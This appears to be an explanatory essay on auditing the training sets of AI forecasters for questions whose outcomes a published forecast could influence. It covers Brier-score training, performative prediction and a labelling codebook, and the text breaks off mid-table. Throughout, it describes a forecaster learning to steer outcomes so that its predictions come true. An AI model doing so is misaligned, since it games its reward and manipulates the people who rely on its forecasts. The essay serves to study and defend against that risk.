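# Measuring the share of influenceable questions in the datasets used to train AI forecasters

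## How AI forecasters are trained on questions, and why influence matters

An AI forecaster is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text) that reads a question about the future and answers with a probability. Developers now train these models on questions that have answers or soon will, and reward them according to how close their probabilities came to what happened. This is called outcome-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that works by trial and reward.

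Some of the questions are about events that a forecast can't affect, such as tomorrow's temperature. Others are about outcomes that people determine, such as an election result, and people read forecasts. On an election question, a model could in principle earn its reward by predicting the result accurately or by publishing a forecast that influences it. A developer can count how many questions in a training set allow this kind of influence.

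### Questions, and where they come from

A forecasting question asks whether a particular event will happen by a particular time. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from 12 December 2023: will SpaceX launch a spacecraft into orbit and bring it back by June 2024? Here 12 December 2023 is the question date, and the forecaster may use only information that was public by then. The answer, yes, became final on 14 March 2024, the resolution date. Resolution means officially settling the answer under the question's written rules. These rules matter because a question about "the highest temperature in London" can't be settled until someone names a weather station.

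Training questions mostly come from forecasting sites, betting exchanges and news articles. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, members post probabilities on questions whose resolution criteria are fixed in advance (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025, *Introducing FORECAST*). Polymarket and Kalshi are exchanges where people bet money on events. A "Yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 37 cents can be read as a probability of 37%. Anyone who thinks the event is likelier than the price implies has an incentive to buy, which pushes the price up (Levy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*). To make questions from the news, developers give articles to a language model, which writes questions that were hard to answer at one date and easy to check at a later one.

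### One training run, step by step

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, started with 10,000 resolved yes/no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close and retrieved news headlines from before that date, so the model would see roughly what a forecaster could have seen then. For a larger experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles, with no human involved. They kept the questions in chronological order and showed each one to the model only once, because it learned the answers on a second pass.

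The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes), which made it small even then. It read the question and the headlines, wrote out its reasoning and ended with one probability. One complete attempt of this kind is a rollout. The reward was the Brier score with a minus sign in front:

$$R = -(p-y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25. An answer with no readable probability received a reward of −1, the lowest possible.

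A raw reward is hard to learn from, because when an unlikely event happens every sensible forecast scores badly. So developers draw several rollouts on the same question (four, in the group-based versions that Turtel and colleagues ran) and credit each rollout with its reward minus the group's average. Training then makes the text of above-average rollouts more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely. Take four rollouts with these invented forecasts:

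| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Minus the group average | Reward if it does not | Minus the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.305 | −0.04 | +0.195 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.025 | −0.16 | +0.075 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.085 | −0.25 | −0.015 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | +0.245 | −0.49 | −0.255 |

All four rollouts are scored against the same outcome, so any single question pushes the model's forecast towards 0% or 100%, depending on what happened. These pushes balance out near the right probability only over many questions.

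The standard recipe, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides each credit by the group's standard deviation, which harms forecasting. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model that way, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without the division. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later explained why. Subtracting the average multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/G$ for a group of $G$ rollouts and leaves its direction unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation changes which forecast training aims for, because the rewards' standard deviation depends on the outcome. In the table, it is about 0.20 if the event happens and 0.165 if it does not. If those four forecasts represented the full range of the model's answers, the division would pull the forecast for an event with an even chance towards 45%.

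Turtel and colleagues tested on 1,265 Polymarket questions, with every forecast dated after the last training question had resolved. The untrained model scored 0.215 (lower is better). Their best version scored 0.190. It combined seven forecasts per question and subtracted a baseline learned by a separate component (a method called ReMax) instead of the group average. The version that used the group average scored nearly the same, at 0.192. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202. Polymarket's own price at the same moment scored 0.151, so training closed about two fifths of the gap between the small model and the market.

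Those numbers are from 2025. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the forecasting company Mantic had trained an agent roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. The training recipe has stayed fairly similar. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes an earlier run on about 10,000 questions generated by a language model, in which Mantic also used a Brier reward, compared rollouts in groups of eight and left out the division.

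### Why the Brier score rewards honesty, and when it stops

One question in the 2025 run asked whether London's highest temperature on 16 February would fall between 37 and 38°F. Another asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron. A forecast can't change London's temperature, but a speaker who has heard about the bet can say the word more often. This difference matters because of how the reward works.

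Let $q$ be the probability that the event happens. Averaged over the two possible outcomes, a forecast of $p$ earns

$$E[R] = -q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2$$

$$= -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only $p$, so the last term is a constant that reflects the event's own uncertainty, and the best choice is $p = q$. A score with this property is strictly proper, which in the definition Ye and colleagues use means that reporting the true probability scores higher on average than any other report. The argument requires that $q$ not depend on $p$. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 as the condition that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote him in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* in order to drop the assumption. The result about group averages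 in *AlphaBet* relies on a version of this assumption, since Ye and colleagues take the rollouts to be independent of the outcome given the evidence.

Now suppose the forecast does affect the event. A ballot measure has a 56% chance of passing if the published forecast is 0, and that chance rises linearly to 76% if the forecast is 1. An honest forecast must match the probability that results from publishing it. Here that forecast is 70%, and its expected Brier score is 0.210. Publishing 77% raises the chance only to about 71%, so the forecast is off by more than five points. Yet its expected score improves to 0.207, because the $q(1-q)$ term falls by more than the squared error adds.

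That is a very small gain, and the size of the influence limits how large it can get. A steeper response allows a larger gain. If the chance runs from 20% at a forecast of 0 to 90% at a forecast of 1, the honest forecast is about 67% and scores 0.222 on average, while a forecast of 1 improves this to 0.100.

Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that the prediction causally affects what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one prediction will still come true after publication if the outcome responds continuously to the prediction. If the outcome is plotted against the prediction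 inside a unit square, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the prediction. The 70% above is such a point.

But even when an honest forecast exists, the score may not reward it, as the ballot example shows. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules, including the Brier score, generally fail to elicit correct forecasts once the forecast affects the outcome. Sometimes every possible forecast, high or low, turns out wrong. In their pandemic example, this happens because officials impose distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing then prevents the infections.

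Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a predictor can score well when its predictions affect outcomes. It can learn to predict the world as it is, or it can steer the world toward a state that is easier to predict. A single forecaster steers when it chooses a forecast for its effect on the outcome rather than for its accuracy.

Elections offer the clearest example of how a public probability might influence an outcome. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes a loop in prediction markets in which a price moves, people read the move as informed opinion about who can win, and they change what they do, which feeds back into the race. A high price can also hurt the favourite if supporters think the matter is settled and stay at home. In both cases the price must first become common knowledge, so a famous forecaster can influence the outcome of a question that an obscure one can't.

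AI forecasters may become widely known. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. The better the forecasts get, the more reason people have to act on them. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and he does not find it reassuring that the world's most powerful companies would control the systems making them.

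### What a count would be good for

The safety worry is that a capable enough system, trained to minimise its prediction error, might learn to influence the world it is supposed to model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) states this objection and answers it with a design that rules out any training loop that selects the predictor for its real-world effects, including choosing between saved versions by their error after deployment. An ordinary Brier reward does not by itself give this guarantee to developers who train on ordinary question sets, so the make-up of the questions is an obvious place for them to start.

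The extra term in the second line of the calculation can give a forecaster an incentive to steer only where $q$ responds to $p$. On a training set made entirely of weather questions, steering brings no reward, however capable the model is. The potential reward grows with the share of influenceable questions, meaning those where the choice of published forecast could shift the probability by more than some stated amount. A high share would still not show that a model had learned to steer. The forecast also has to be published before the event happens. That was impossible in the 2025 run, where the questions had already resolved, but in live training, as in *FutureWorld* (2026), the event is still ahead. A developer can measure the share by reading the questions before any training, and can change it by choosing different ones.

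As of early December 2026, no published audit seems to label the influenceable questions in a forecasting training set. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges for AI forecasting, but they don't count the questions affected. The nearest evidence comes from counts made for other purposes. A study in the journal PNAS, summarised by Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, covered about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold across twelve domains. It checked calibration, that is, whether events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and found that by and large they do. Calibration doesn't measure influence, though, because a forecast that brings about its own probability is also perfectly calibrated.

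Mantic's count is closer to an actual training set. About 848,000 numerical questions resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026, and roughly 304,000 remained after the company removed duplicates. Removing sports, weather and crypto prices left 6,600. Removing questions Mantic considered low-quality, such as what someone will say, how many views a video will get or where a price will stand the next day, left 3,900. Mantic was filtering for usefulness, but the filter removed both weather questions, which are among the hardest to influence, and questions about what someone will say, which are among the easiest. The share of influenceable questions could therefore have risen or fallen between the 304,000 and the 3,900, and finding out would require labeling them.

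## Whether a forecast made in training can reach its outcome

An auditor should examine how the developer trains the model before examining the questions. Steering an outcome can earn the model a reward only if its forecast comes before the event, reaches someone who can affect the event, and then counts in a later update of the model. Unless all three conditions hold, an election question offers no more reward for steering than a question about the temperature in Dallas.

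Most developers train on questions whose outcomes are already fixed. A few train on open questions and keep the forecasts private. A developer could also train on forecasts that people read or that a program trades on.

### Training on resolved questions

Turtel and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Mantic all trained on questions that had already resolved. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Mantic's questions date from August 2024 to December 2025. The model's knowledge cutoff was earlier, so it had to forecast outcomes that Mantic already knew.

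The influence size of a question is the most that the probability $q$ of its outcome could change depending on which forecast $p$ someone publishes. When a model trains on resolved questions, every question's influence size is zero, because the outcome $y$ is already settled and $q$ is 1 or 0 whatever the model forecasts. The model can therefore raise its reward $-(p-y)^2$ only by moving $p$ closer to $y$.

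A forecast made in training can't affect an outcome that has already been decided, whatever the question is about. Lightning Rod generated the training set for its Foresight V3 model from old news articles. The company's *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster* gives the example of whether regulators would approve Capital One's purchase of Discover by the end of March 2025. Regulators might well have noticed a prominent forecast at the time, but a model trained on this question later would make its forecast after they had decided.

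Letting the model search the live web doesn't allow its forecasts to affect questions that have already settled. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,113 settled Polymarket questions and let it run its own searches during each rollout. To keep outcomes from leaking into the forecasts, they blocked prediction-market sites, dropped pages dated after each question's cutoff, and had a second language model check the remaining pages. If those filters fail, the model learns to look up answers, which ruins the training but doesn't let the model influence the outcomes.

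Forecasts that humans published earlier may still have influenced the outcomes a model is trained on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the whole industry planned around. Elections may work in a similar way. If Polymarket's prices changed turnout in 2024, the result includes that effect, and a model trained on the result can learn to predict it. Training then makes the model better at predicting a world that forecasts have influenced, but doesn't reward it for influencing that world, because its own forecast came too late to affect the outcome.

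Levy used human odds directly in the reward by training on the current Polymarket price instead of the outcome for the 512 yes/no questions with the highest trading volume. Even so, the model's answers could not change a price once Levy had recorded it.

When the questions in a dataset have already resolved, classifying them by subject therefore measures the share whose outcomes a forecaster could influence if the developer asked them live and published the answers. That share is useful to know if the developer plans to do so, or worries about habits that a model carries from training into deployment. It does not measure any incentive in the training run itself.

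### Live training with private forecasts

*FutureWorld*, which its developers describe as the first open environment where agents learn directly from the outcomes of their own predictions, collects upcoming events from 72 websites each day and turns them into yes/no questions. The developers counted about 2,050 questions a day that passed a quality filter. A resampling step then cuts these to a target of 500, spread more evenly across subjects.

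At 20:00 FutureWorld gives the model questions that should resolve the next day. The model must search the web at least once before answering, and it makes four attempts at each question. FutureWorld stores these attempts without a reward. At 20:30 the following day it looks up the outcomes, adds a Brier reward to each stored attempt and updates the model. The developers ran this for eight days on three small open models, whose forecasts generally improved.

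For those 24 and a half hours the event is still ahead, so the timing would allow a forecast to influence it. But the forecasts sit in storage and nobody outside the project reads them, so the influence size is close to zero. The reason differs from the one in resolved-question training and is easier to get wrong, because a new dashboard or an extra tool for the agent could change the influence size even if the questions stay the same.

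Two details affect which questions an auditor should count. Over five days, FutureWorld discarded an average of 35.65% of its questions because it could not find their outcomes, so only about 320 of the 500 can produce a reward. Some of those 320 may have had outcomes that were fixed before the forecast was made. For example, if a statistics office has already compiled last month's inflation figure and will release it in the morning, the question is still open, but no forecast will change the number.

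Search queries are the most obvious way the model could affect an outcome during training. Two thousand rollouts a day mean at least two thousand searches, which go through Serper, a service that returns Google results. Training adjusts the queries as well as the forecasts, because FutureWorld treats both as the model's actions. So training could in principle reward a query that somehow affected an event.

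Influence through search queries looks very weak. A query reveals a topic and perhaps a hunch, and a couple of thousand queries are a tiny fraction of the billions that Google handles daily. The way training assigns credit weakens this route further, because all four rollouts on a question share one outcome. If one rollout's search made the event more likely, it would be more likely for the other three too. If all four had given the same forecast, none would score above the group's average, and the search would get no credit.

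An agent's ability to influence the outcome it forecasts depends more on its tools than on its search queries. FutureWorld's agents can only search. An agent that could also post online, send messages or place bets could affect the event even if its developer never published its probabilities.

FutureWorld also runs a small daily benchmark, and one of its example questions asks which of 22 words or phrases, from "Banana" to "TikTok", Google will say on its next earnings call. The people on that call choose their own words, so a published forecast might well change the answer. While the forecast stays private, it can't. (An agent using FutureWorld's search tool would be sending its queries about Google to Google, but whoever writes the script for an earnings call is unlikely to read them.)

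Some systems train on forecasts made both before and after the outcome. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoForesight, which searches for evidence while a question is open and saves what it finds. After the event, reinforcement learning samples new forecasts from the saved evidence and rewards those that match the outcome. These forecasts come too late to influence the outcome. But Chen and colleagues also fine-tune the model on successful attempts from the saved pool, which were made while the question was still open. An auditor of such a system needs a timestamp for every rollout, because a single label for the whole project would be wrong for some of them.

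EvoForesight also uses the model's errors to decide what kinds of question to generate next, so the share of influenceable questions measured in one round may be out of date by the next.

### Live training with forecasts that others can see

People who see a forecast may act on it, even if it is a poor one. In an experiment described in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants chose to take either one box or two while an AI predicted their choice. Participants were not told that the AI's predictions followed a fixed policy. When it always predicted two boxes, participants moved towards taking two, and its accuracy rose significantly. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. So a forecast may influence people in one direction and hardly at all in the other. The AI never updated its predictions, so it influenced people without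 being rewarded for it.

Forecasting tournaments come close to this arrangement. In Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, bots had to forecast with no human in the loop and explain each forecast in a comment. The audience for a bot's reasoning can be limited. In its 2024 bot tournament, Metaculus kept questions open for 24 hours and hid each bot's reasoning from competitors until the question closed. Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup alongside human forecasters.

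In these tournaments, outcomes mostly affect the bots through the people who develop them. Metaculus tells newcomers that they can enter an early version of a bot and improve it during the season. A developer who keeps the version that scored best is selecting on real-world results, slowly and by hand. The design for a disinterested predictor in the previous section rules out this kind of selection as well as automatic training. Mantic's first entries in the Metaculus Cup, in the summer and fall of 2025, used models that it had not fine-tuned, so its public forecasts were separate from its training runs.

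Trading agents go further, because a trade can move a public price. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave language models accounts on real prediction markets and had them trade every 15 to 45 minutes. Each time, the agent received its recent results and a summary of its winning and losing patterns. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that six models traded on Kalshi for 57 days with $10,000 each, and all lost between 16% and 31%.

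This creates a weak feedback loop. The agent trades on a public exchange before the event, and its results affect its later actions, but only through the text it reads, because the model's weights do not change. A trader's stake in the outcome is also simpler than a forecaster's. An agent holding 100 "Yes" shares gains a dollar on average for each percentage point by which the event becomes more likely, whatever probability it stated.

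*ACE-Trader* (2026) learns a little more permanently. After its trades settle, it updates a component that selects which memories its trading models read, but it keeps the language models frozen. If the account is simulated, neither the trades nor the updates affect a real market.

UniPat AI (2026) publishes its EchoZ model's forecasts and has run five EchoZ agents in live markets. It also trains the model on events that have not happened yet, but it sets the reward with a rubric, a list of criteria for good reasoning, without waiting for the outcome. UniPat AI prefers rubrics whose scores agree with rankings based on real results. If a forecast influenced an outcome, that could therefore affect later training, but only by changing which rubric the company picks.

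As of early December 2026, no published work seems to describe a system that updates a model's weights on the outcomes of forecasts it had already made public. Wang and colleagues suggest one reason. Their agent trades real money on Polymarket, but they consider large-scale training on live markets infeasible because every exploratory trade costs money. Publishing forecasts costs little, so that argument doesn't apply to it. A company that already publishes its forecasts and trains on resolved questions would only need to add its own past forecasts to the training set, and it would have little reason to announce that it had done so.

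### Redwood's two examples

*Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes a kind of live training for long-range questions and describes how it could go wrong. A model that optimizes only for rewards that arrive soon after it answers has no incentive to forecast an event months away accurately, and may produce a forecast that merely looks impressive.

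Redwood's solution is a chain of shorter forecasts. For a presidential election in November, the developer asks the model in August what it will predict in September about its own October forecast. In September the developer asks what it will predict in October, and in October who will win. The developer rewards the August and September answers for matching the next answer, and the October answer for matching the election result. The method resembles temporal difference learning, in which later estimates are the training targets for earlier ones.

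One of Redwood's conditions is that the forecast does not substantially affect the answer. A widely known election forecast breaks this condition, which gives the model an incentive to make forecasts that come true because it made them.

In the post's other example, several AI companies informally agree to use a forecasting system to coordinate. They ask it whether their competitors will stick to cautious release schedules over the next six months, and it predicts that competitive pressure will make most of them speed up. Each company reads this, decides that it can't slow down alone, and speeds up. The forecast was accurate mainly because the companies believed it.

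An auditor needs to know whether anyone who could change the event saw the forecast, and a label of "public" or "private" doesn't settle that. A forecast read by only a handful of people at rival AI companies would count as private by most standards, but it could still affect the outcome if those readers decide it. A forecast of next week's rainfall wouldn't affect the rain even if a million strangers read it.

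Chaining also lets a forecast affect its own score without affecting the event. Suppose a model predicts on Monday what it will forecast on Thursday for Saturday's temperature in Dallas. If the Thursday model can read Monday's answer and repeats it, Monday's forecast scores perfectly whatever the weather. Scoring Thursday's answer against Saturday's actual temperature still pushes that answer toward accuracy, which is why Redwood considers this final reward essential. In a chained scheme, even a weather question can have an influence size above zero at the intermediate steps.

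Redwood mentions some possible remedies, such as asking for forecasts about a counterfactual world without such forecasters, or building models that ignore the effect of their predictions on other agents. It notes that these have their own problems and would need adapting, and warns that the difficulty grows if the AI acts in the world between forecasts. Boeken and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to condition the forecast on the variable through which it affects the outcome. In their pandemic example, the forecast affects infections only through the officials' decision on distancing. A forecaster could give one probability of many infections with distancing and another without it, and publishing them would change neither probability.

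### Three things to establish before counting

Before labelling any questions, an auditor can ask the developer for the following, ideally for each rollout:

1. When did the model make the forecast, and was the outcome already fixed? If it was, the influence size is zero whatever the subject. The relevant date is when the event was settled, which may be earlier than the official resolution.
2. Who could see the forecast, or anything else the model sent out, before the event? The list should include search services, staff, customers, other traders and later versions of the model, and should mark anyone able to change the outcome. This becomes the assumption about the audience on which the share depends.
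3. Did the outcome feed a later update? Changes to the weights count, and so do a rewritten prompt, a new rubric and a developer's choice of which version to keep.

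## Deciding what counts as an influenceable question

Once an auditor knows when the model made its forecasts and who could have read them, labellers can classify the questions. They need a codebook, which is a set of written rules for classifying each question. The rules have to state exactly what to look for before auditors can test how often two labellers agree.

### Influence size and the threshold

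Let $q_A(p)$ be the probability that the event happens if the forecaster publishes $p$ to an audience $A$. The influence size for that audience is the distance between the highest and lowest values this probability takes as $p$ runs from 0 to 1:

$$\delta_A = \max_p q_A(p) - \min_p q_A(p)$$

A question is influenceable for audience $A$ if $\delta_A$ is greater than a threshold $\tau$. A threshold of one percentage point ($\tau = 0.01$) is workable. The ballot measure whose chance of passing rose from 56% to 76% with the forecast has an influence size of 20 points, so it qualifies. In the pandemic example from Boeken and colleagues, the influence size is the whole difference that distancing makes. That question also qualifies, because a self-defeating forecast changes the outcome as much as a self-fulfilling one.

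A labeller should ask whether a forecast of 90% would lead to a different outcome than a forecast of 10%, because the formula compares one forecast with another rather than with no forecast. A politician who learns that strangers are betting on which words he will use may change what he says whatever the odds are. That change is an effect of the question, so it gives a forecaster no reason to prefer one number to another.

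Measuring influence as a change in probability also means that a question about whether it will rain on some day next month has an influence size of zero for any practical purpose. A published forecast might eventually change the outcome, because its readers' movements disturb the air and the atmosphere is chaotic. But nobody could know beforehand whether publishing 80% would make rain likelier than publishing 20%, so the probability stays the same even if the outcome differs.

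Forecasts can have much larger effects on some questions than on others about the same subject. A forecast that discourages a few thousand supporters can decide an election if the candidates are level in the polls, but not if one leads by 40 points. Labellers therefore need to know how open the question was on the date of the forecast, which they often can't tell from the question's text alone.

Suppose someone could run an event 100 times with the forecast that makes it most likely and 100 times with the forecast that makes it least likely. The question exceeds the one-point threshold if the event would happen, on average, more than one extra time in the first hundred runs. Nobody can rerun a real event such as an election, so the label is a judgement, and no labeller can tell 0.8 points from 1.2. It also helps to record whether the influence size seems to exceed ten points. If the share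 of influenceable questions falls from 40% at the one-point threshold to 5% at the ten-point threshold, forecasts have only a slight influence on most of the influenceable questions.

### The audience

Influence size depends on who reads the forecast and whether they believe it. Three settings cover most of what a developer might do:

- Nobody sees it. The developer stores the forecast until the event is over, as FutureWorld does.
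- A few clients see it. Ten firms pay for the forecasts, plan or trade on them, and keep them to themselves. None of the ten decides the outcome, unless the auditor knows otherwise.
- The general public sees it. The forecast appears on a popular site before the event, news outlets quote it, and readers give it about as much weight as they now give a Polymarket price.

With no audience, every question has an influence size of zero. With an audience of ten client firms, the ballot measure's influence size stays very close to zero, because ten firms can't swing a vote by reading a forecast. One of them might donate to a campaign, but hardly enough to matter. With the general public as the audience, the influence size reaches 20 points, and the label changes from no to yes.

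Redwood's question about AI companies' release schedules may count as influenceable even if the forecaster has only ten clients, as long as those clients include the companies concerned. An auditor who reports that a third of a dataset is influenceable also has to state the audience and the threshold, because the figure can't be interpreted without them.

### The decision tree

Having fixed the audience, a labeller works through four steps.

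1. Who or what determines the outcome? Choose nature (including pure chance, such as a roulette wheel), a market, an electorate, an institution or one person. If the answer is nature, go to step 4.
2. Could the people who determine the outcome see the forecast while they could still change it? If not, go to step 4.
3. Would a forecast of 90% lead them to act differently than a forecast of 10%, by enough to move the probability more than one point? If so, the question is influenceable.
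4. Could anyone who sees the forecast change the measurement or announcement that resolves the question, and would the forecast give them a reason to? If so, the question is influenceable. If not, it isn't.

At any step the labeller may answer "cannot tell" and note where the trouble arose.

Step 2 is mostly a matter of dates. The answer is no once a committee has voted, even if it hasn't announced the result.

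Step 3 takes the most judgement, and two considerations help. The first is how hard it is for the people involved to act differently. A speaker can say a word a few more times far more easily than a government can move an army. The second is whether they care about the forecast itself, because they want to confirm it, defy it or avoid surprising those who rely on it. A central bank's rate-setting committee has its own economists and doesn't need an outsider's opinion about what it will do next. But if investors trust the outsider and have traded on a forecast of 95% for a cut, leaving rates alone may upset markets, and the committee may weigh that. If the decision was already close, this could change the probability of a cut by more than a percentage point.

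Step 4 catches questions about nature. Under the rules, the highest temperature in a city means the highest reading at one weather station, and a person with a heat source could raise it. A gambler has a motive to do that, while someone who only reads forecasts has hardly any. The forecast could still matter indirectly, because tampering pays more if the forecast pushes the price of a "Yes" share down to 3 cents than if the price is 30 cents. The chance that anyone tries and succeeds is surely far below one percentage point for an official station, but it may not be that low for a question that resolves on an online poll or a video's view count.

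### Sorting questions by who decides them

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective has already carried out the first step of the tree for a large set of markets, though its aim was to learn where people with secret information might be betting. Its *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers every market that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. The Collective sorted the 22,185 political markets, a small minority of the total, by what it calls the outcome maker.

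| Outcome maker | Topics | Markets | Share of political markets | Insider risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution or small group | Military, foreign affairs, domestic policy, courts, appointments, party matters, central banks | 7,547 | 34.0% | High |
| Individual politician | What a politician says, attends or does in business | 8,957 | 40.4% | Medium |
| Electorate or general public | Elections, approval ratings | 5,681 | 25.6% | Low |

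The Collective used two dictionaries of terms to assign each market to one of twelve topics, corrected the results by hand, and then gave every topic a single outcome maker. An auditor could copy this method for political questions in an afternoon, but would need to add nature and markets as outcome makers for other questions.

These shares don't show what share of the questions is influenceable. The outcome of every political market in the table depends on people's actions, so all of them pass step 1. An auditor who treated only the markets on individual politicians as influenceable would report 40.4%. Including the electorate would raise that to 66.0%, and including institutions would raise it to 100%. Choosing among these figures requires applying the other three steps to each question, because the same topic can include both landslides and close races.

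The Collective's risk ranking also differs from a ranking by how easily a forecast could influence the outcome. It rates institutions highest because many people are involved in their decisions, so more people know the outcome in advance. A politician's choice of words involves few insiders. But a published forecast's influence doesn't depend on the number of insiders, and one person making a free choice is probably the easiest to influence.

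The betting record fits this, but only weakly. The Collective looked at longshot bets, in which one account staked at least $2,500 within an hour at a price of 35 cents or less. These won 27.6% of the time in institutional markets and 14.7% of the time in markets on individual politicians. The Collective suggests that even insiders may be unable to predict a personal decision. If so, the politician may often still be undecided, and a forecast could influence the decision. But there were only 422 longshot bets on individual politicians, compared with 8,658 on institutions.

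The share of influenceable questions also depends on whether markets are weighted by the money traded. Markets on individual politicians make up 40.4% of political markets, but they average about $80,000 in trades, compared with $1.9 million for markets on the electorate. By these figures, the politicians' markets account for less than 4% of the money traded in political markets. A developer who trains on the most heavily traded questions, as Levy did, would include few of them.

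### The regulator's test

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees the exchanges that sell event contracts to the public. Core Principle 3, in section 5(d)(3) of the Commodity Exchange Act, allows these exchanges to list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation". This legal requirement seems close to a test of whether a question can be influenced.

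How to apply the principle to event contracts is less clear. In March 2026 CFTC staff reminded exchanges of the principle and of the existing guidance on it, Appendix C, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Staff Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026). That month the commission also asked the public, in a Federal Register notice (2026), how to decide whether an event contract is readily susceptible to manipulation and which factors to consider.

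By September the staff had an answer for one type of contract. Randall (2026), in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*, describes an advisory on contracts that settle on whether a named person says certain words, attends an event or physically interacts with someone. The staff now presume that these are susceptible to manipulation, so an exchange that wants to list one has to show that its safeguards are adequate. The advisory doesn't ban the contracts or create new legal duties. Staff will weigh four factors:

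- whether the person who controls the outcome has legal, professional or fiduciary duties that would credibly deter manipulation
- whether others could manipulate the contract by putting pressure on that person
- whether outsiders can verify what the person did, under real public scrutiny
- whether the exchange's surveillance and limits on traders' positions suit the particular contract

A labeller can use the first two factors for step 3 of the tree. A judge with a duty to ignore public opinion is less likely to respond to a forecast than a podcast host. A forecast can also affect the outcome through other people. For example, a reporter who reads that the president will probably mention Ukraine 20 times can ask him about Ukraine. The fourth factor concerns gambling on the exchange, so it doesn't apply to a published forecast.

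For step 4, the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (June 2026) is more useful. It would count vague or overly complex settlement terms against certain contracts and favour criteria that are clear, objective and publicly verifiable. Vague terms matter for influence because the person settling the question has to interpret them, and may lean towards "Yes" if a respected forecaster has put it at 97%.

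The test and the tree differ most on elections. Randall explains that the staff contrast mention contracts with contracts on Federal Reserve decisions, election results and aggregate sports scores, which no single person controls. That is a good reason to think a trader can't easily rig an election, but a published forecast could still influence one because it reaches millions of voters at once.

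### Insider knowledge, manipulation and influence

One scheme deals with insider knowledge, where somebody learns the answer before the public does. The other deals with manipulation, where somebody with money at stake changes the outcome, or misleads others to change the price. Neither problem is the same as influence by a published forecast, which can happen without anyone having secret information or placing a bet.

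The distinction between controlling an outcome and knowing it early already appears in enforcement cases. Mondaq's *Know the Outcome?* describes two cases from a CFTC advisory where traders allegedly knew the answer before they traded, either because they could control it or because they learned it before its public release.

An auditor who used insider risk as a stand-in for influence would misjudge both of the following questions. The first asks who will win the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, with a few hours left before the announcement. The Collective notes that officials investigated bets placed in those hours. Insider knowledge was possible because the committee had already chosen, but that also meant no bet or forecast could change the winner, so the influence size was zero. The second question is the ballot measure. Nobody knows the result beforehand and no single trader controls it, yet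 its influence size for the general public is 20 points.

They can also occur together in one question. In July 2026 the CFTC settled its first case alleging manipulation in a prediction market, against the former congressman George Santos. It found that he had traded a contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while posting misleading statements on social media to move its price. He gave up about $17,570 in profits, paid a $17,500 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban, without admitting wrongdoing, according to Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026). Santos knew his plans, could change them, and was watching the price. A forecast that moved the price would have changed how much he stood to gain from attending or staying at home.

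### Nine questions with labels

The next table uses a threshold of one point. Every question in it has the label "no" when nobody sees the forecast, so it shows only the other two audiences. Two of the questions come from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which uses them to illustrate problems with testing AI forecasters on past events.

| Question | Who or what decides | Ten clients | General public | Reason |
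|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will the highest temperature in Dallas be tomorrow? | Nature | No | No | No reader can warm the city |
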